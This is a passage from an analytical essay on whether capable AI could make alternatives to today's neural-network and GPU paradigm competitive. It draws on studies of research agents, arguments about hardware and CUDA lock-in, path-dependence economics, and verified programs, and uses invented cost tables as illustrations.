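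Agents that run experiments also tend to reuse known methods. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven frontier models 36 long tasks in AI research and engineering. Of the 252 best solutions, one for each model and task, only three counted as new approaches. In *ResearchGym* (2026), more than 20 attempts to help a network learn new tasks without forgetting old ones all combined a small trainable addition to the network with a penalty for changing its important weights. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) tested agents as chip architects and found one new mechanism in 72 designs, and that mechanism made performance worse.

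The tasks explain part of this. Li, Yang and colleagues scored the agents on performance after 2 to 12 hours, and a sensible human engineer with that deadline would also start with known techniques. None of these studies compares models trained on a narrow literature with models trained on a broad one, so they cannot show that the literature is the cause.

Other results suggest that developers can change the behaviour. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes training a model with 8 billion weights to explore. A measure of how evenly its proposals covered seven broad types of research rose from 0.738 to 0.943, equivalent to about 1.4 more types. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents prompted to be bold produced ideas that experts judged more novel but slightly less feasible than human ones. Systems designed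 to carry a project from idea to finished paper produced feasible but often unoriginal ideas.

An agent can also learn from its own experiments that the literature is wrong about a new case. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designed an unusual image-recognition network. The agent preferred small, safe steps and missed some known results that its instructions named, but it found that one standard result did not hold for this kind of network.

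Narrowness therefore looks more like a default than a fixed limit. An AI also may not need to invent the next paradigm from nothing. Neural networks were in the literature throughout the years when most researchers ignored them, and training a model on the literature also exposes it to today's unpopular methods. Judging which of these methods deserve an expensive test is harder, and those with a high efficiency penalty cost more to test.

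### Running a new paradigm on old chips

Byrnes expects GPUs to work well enough for the next paradigm after some software research, though he doesn't expect them to be the best possible chips for it. He points out that GPUs were originally made for graphics and that people already use them for many algorithms other than deep neural networks. He also expects the software work to happen early, while the new paradigm still seems unimportant to most people.

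Byrnes's guess about how much computing is needed makes this more plausible. He thinks one consumer gaming GPU might be enough to train and run a brain-like AI at human level and human speed. If the algorithm suited the chip poorly and ran 30 times slower, it would need about 30 gaming GPUs, which a university group could afford. But the guess concerns an algorithm nobody has found, so it doesn't show whether GPUs would suit other alternatives.

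The methods researchers have tried give mixed support to the idea that a capable AI could make a different paradigm competitive. State-space models had an equivalent matrix form that suited GPUs, but nobody has found one for spiking networks. AI could search for such forms with far less effort than people can, but some methods may not have one.

If Byrnes is right, the installed base would help a new paradigm. Alexander argues that the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up, and that companies have now done this. A laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm could move it to existing data centres immediately if it runs well on their hardware.

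Gwern Branwen's *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* argues that training could become much more serial, meaning each step must wait for the one before. Training is already partly serial. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that the calculations within a step run in parallel, but every GPU must share its results before the next step can begin. Today each step processes a huge batch of examples, which keeps many GPUs busy. A better method might use billions of small steps, perhaps with one example each. A few dozen or a few hundred GPUs could then do all the useful work, and adding more would only slow them down.

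Such training would favour the chip that finishes a single step fastest. In Gwern's example, a specialised chip takes 1 millisecond per step and Nvidia's B200 takes 50. A half-year training run on the specialised chip has about 16 billion steps and would take 25 years on the B200. A company with slower chips could not catch up by buying more of them.

Gwern's candidate for such a chip comes from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. The essay cites the company's own figures for solving a set of equations, which are about 2,000 microseconds per step on a cluster of ordinary processors and 28 on the Cerebras chip. Gwern describes this as more than 200 times as fast, but 2,000 divided by 28 is about 71. The comparison is also with ordinary processors, so it is weak evidence of the chip's advantage over GPUs in training.

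Gwern puts the probability of a serial shift below 25 percent. He thinks it more likely that today's approach continues or that training comes to rely on searching through many possible answers. Search divides easily among machines, so existing data centres would still be useful. Gwern still recommends that a company spending over $100 billion on GPUs put more than $100 million into a hedge, such as options to buy Cerebras chips.

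The serial case supports the premise that a new method could run badly on installed chips, but it undermines the conclusion, because the new method wins anyway. It learns so much better that companies abandon their existing machines for it. An alternative that is only as good as current AI would not give them that reason to switch.

### Scarce software and late chips

The premise that software will stay scarce has the least support of the six. In tests, agents write correct kernels for most familiar operations and have produced fast ones for a chip with little public documentation. A new method would lack the extensive tuning that the dominant one has already received. Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* reports that 400 Nvidia engineers spent four months making the DeepSeek-R1 model run four times as fast on the same GPUs, partly by using 4-bit numbers. That is about 133 years of engineering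 work, or $67 million at $500,000 per engineer a year. A startup with ten engineers would need about 13 years to do as much by hand.

Two specialists in chip software doubt that agents will remove the problem soon. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* quotes Bing Xu, who founded a chip-software startup that Nvidia bought, as saying that "verification is the biggest bottleneck". Chris Lattner of the software company Modular calls the excitement overblown, because tuning code for real use is harder than writing it and agents have few public examples to learn from. Both sell expertise in this kind of software, so they have reason to stress its difficulty. The work they describe also takes time and computing power, but that does not mean agents cannot do it.

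New chips are a harder obstacle to overcome, because manufacturing and testing take months even if AI produces the design instantly. But a chip already on sale might suit a new paradigm, as graphics cards suited neural networks. Besides Cerebras's chips, the options include FPGAs, neuromorphic chips and processors from Groq, whose technology Nvidia licensed in late 2025. Groq's chips keep data in very fast on-chip memory, but each holds only 500 megabytes. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights would fill 1,000 of them, so Nvidia combines them with GPUs. A smaller model of a different kind could run on Groq's chips alone.

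### The same AI help for the dominant paradigm

Nvidia's engineers have coding agents too. Ian Buck, who created CUDA, told Computer Weekly that AI-written code is "accelerating CUDA adoption" because agents write and tune CUDA kernels and make good use of its libraries. Ankit Patel, a vice-president at Nvidia, says the company uses agents to develop CUDA faster and test it on a larger scale, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage. Nvidia also provides a server that gives any coding agent up-to-date CUDA documentation and examples, while a new chip has no comparable collection.

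Both executives have an interest in presenting AI as good for Nvidia, but their account is plausible. Xu makes the more careful point that the outcome depends on whether rivals catch up faster than Nvidia moves ahead.

The table uses invented figures to show why equal gains matter. It starts with an alternative that costs six times as much as the dominant method for the same work.

| | Dominant method, per year | Alternative, per year |
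|---|---|---|
| Without AI help | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| AI makes both four times cheaper | $250 million | $1.5 billion |
| AI cuts the dominant method's cost by a fifth and the alternative's by nine tenths | $800 million | $600 million |

With equal gains, the alternative still costs six times as much, but the extra cost falls from $5 billion to $1.25 billion. That reduction matters to a customer willing to pay extra for a system that people can check.

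For kernels, gains like those in the last row are more likely because the Transformer's kernels have little room left for improvement. The new method's advantage is temporary, since it also runs out of easy improvements.

Across research as a whole, AI agents may help the dominant paradigm more than its competitors. Agents are good at improving something that already works and has a clear score, and a large language model fits that description better than an untested idea does. Agents also need computing power for their experiments, and the companies that own most of it earn their money from neural networks. Alexander expects these companies to avoid the risk of a new paradigm as long as larger language models keep getting better, and to try existing proposals if progress stops.

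An alternative therefore has its best chance if someone pays for a period of concentrated AI work on it. It does not need as much of this help as Transformers receive, because a small budget could remove most of the software penalty from a method that nobody has tuned, while the same budget would hardly change the cost of running Transformers.

### Kinds of lock-in

Economists have long debated whether markets can get stuck with inferior technology. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* lists three conditions that Paul David associated with it: the parts of the technology depend on one another, a common technique becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and investments are hard to reverse. AI meets all three conditions. Models, kernels and chips have to fit together, each new CUDA user makes its libraries more worthwhile, and a company cannot resell a GPU without a loss.

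These conditions do not show that anyone is making a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which they illustrate with the rival video formats VHS and Beta:

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. VHS and Beta might have been equally good, so it did not matter which one won.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this at the time. Beta might have proved better only after most people had bought VHS.
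- **Third degree:** people know of a better option that is worth the cost of switching, yet they do not take it. Every owner might prefer Beta but keep VHS because everyone else has it.

Only the third kind is a failure that people could remedy at an acceptable cost. Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare, partly because anyone who sees the loss has a reason to organise a switch. They treat the cost of switching like any other cost, so an old technology can be worth keeping even if nobody would choose it today.

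Suppose a company's old chips cost $30 million a year to run. A better system would cost $15 million a year to run and another $25 million a year to buy, or $40 million in total. The company should keep its old chips until they wear out, which is when this kind of lock-in ends. It must then spend $25 million a year on replacements of either kind, so it should switch to the new technology, which would cost $40 million a year instead of $55 million.

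By this standard, a hardware lottery is at most second-degree path dependence unless someone can point to a better paradigm that is worth the cost of switching, and so far nobody has. A capable AI could change that by testing neglected methods to find out whether a better one exists, and by making it cheaper to write software and design chips. People could then remedy some lock-in that is now too expensive to escape.

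Chip makers and model developers might still fail to coordinate, because each may wait for the other to go first. Companies can reduce this problem by sharing the gains, as AMD did when it offered its own shares to OpenAI in return for OpenAI using its GPUs.

Safety adds a problem that bargaining between these companies would not solve. If a verifiable AI mainly protected people who neither build nor buy it, buyers would gain little by choosing it, so switching could be worthwhile for society but unprofitable for every company. Because Liebowitz and Margolis's definition includes benefits to society, this would be third-degree lock-in if a workable rule or subsidy could fix it.

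### Competitive or good enough

To compete on cost, an alternative paradigm has to do the same work for less money, which is a demanding standard. For some uses, it only has to do the job well enough, at a price below what being able to check its work is worth. Mateos-Garcia and Klinger say the opacity of deep learning is a larger drawback in health care than in social media or search. Jensen and colleagues recommend symbolic methods for tasks that need explanation or formal verification.

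In another example with invented figures, a railway wants AI to help control its signals. A neural network costs $1 million a year to run, but the railway spends another $8 million on staff and tests to guard against its errors. A checkable system costs $6 million to run and $1 million to supervise, so it is cheaper overall, at $7 million against $9 million, despite costing six times as much to run. If AI cut both systems' running costs to a quarter and supervision costs stayed the same, the checkable system would cost $2.5 million in total and the neural network $8.25 million. AI might also make neural networks easier to supervise, which would reduce the checkable system's advantage.

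Customers like the railway could pay for the early development of a new paradigm, as video gamers did for the GPU. Public bodies could add to that demand. Mateos-Garcia and Klinger suggest funding research outside deep learning, creating tests that reward the strengths of alternatives, and penalising harm to others through regulation.

A company or country that wants the most capable AI for its money would still choose the neural network, and with a sixfold difference in cost, it could run six times as much of it. People who hope that verifiable systems will replace the most powerful neural networks therefore need either a much cheaper alternative or rules that competitors also follow. A system that is just good enough would replace them only where customers or regulators require a system they can check.

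### Ordinary programs as the end product

The chip matters much less if AI's final product is an ordinary program. A neural network running on GPUs can write, test and improve the program, which can then run on a common processor without the network. Google's AlphaEvolve already improves programs this way.

The program can also come with a proof. The developer first writes a specification, which for a sorting program might require the output to contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. The AI then writes the program and a mathematical proof that it meets the specification for every possible input. A small, trusted checker verifies each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the neural network that wrote the program.

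In this case the installed base helps the alternative, because GPUs do the expensive search for a program once and common processors with mature software then run it. If the search costs $10 million and people run the program a billion times, it adds one cent to each run. Better neural networks also make such programs cheaper to find, so gains to the dominant paradigm no longer put the alternative further behind.

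The method works only if someone can write down exactly what the program should do. That is possible for sorting, encryption, and many rules in banking or railway signalling. Nobody can write a complete specification for a helpful conversation or for recognising a tumour in a scan. A program for those tasks would probably have to call a neural network while it runs, and the proof would cover only the code around the network.
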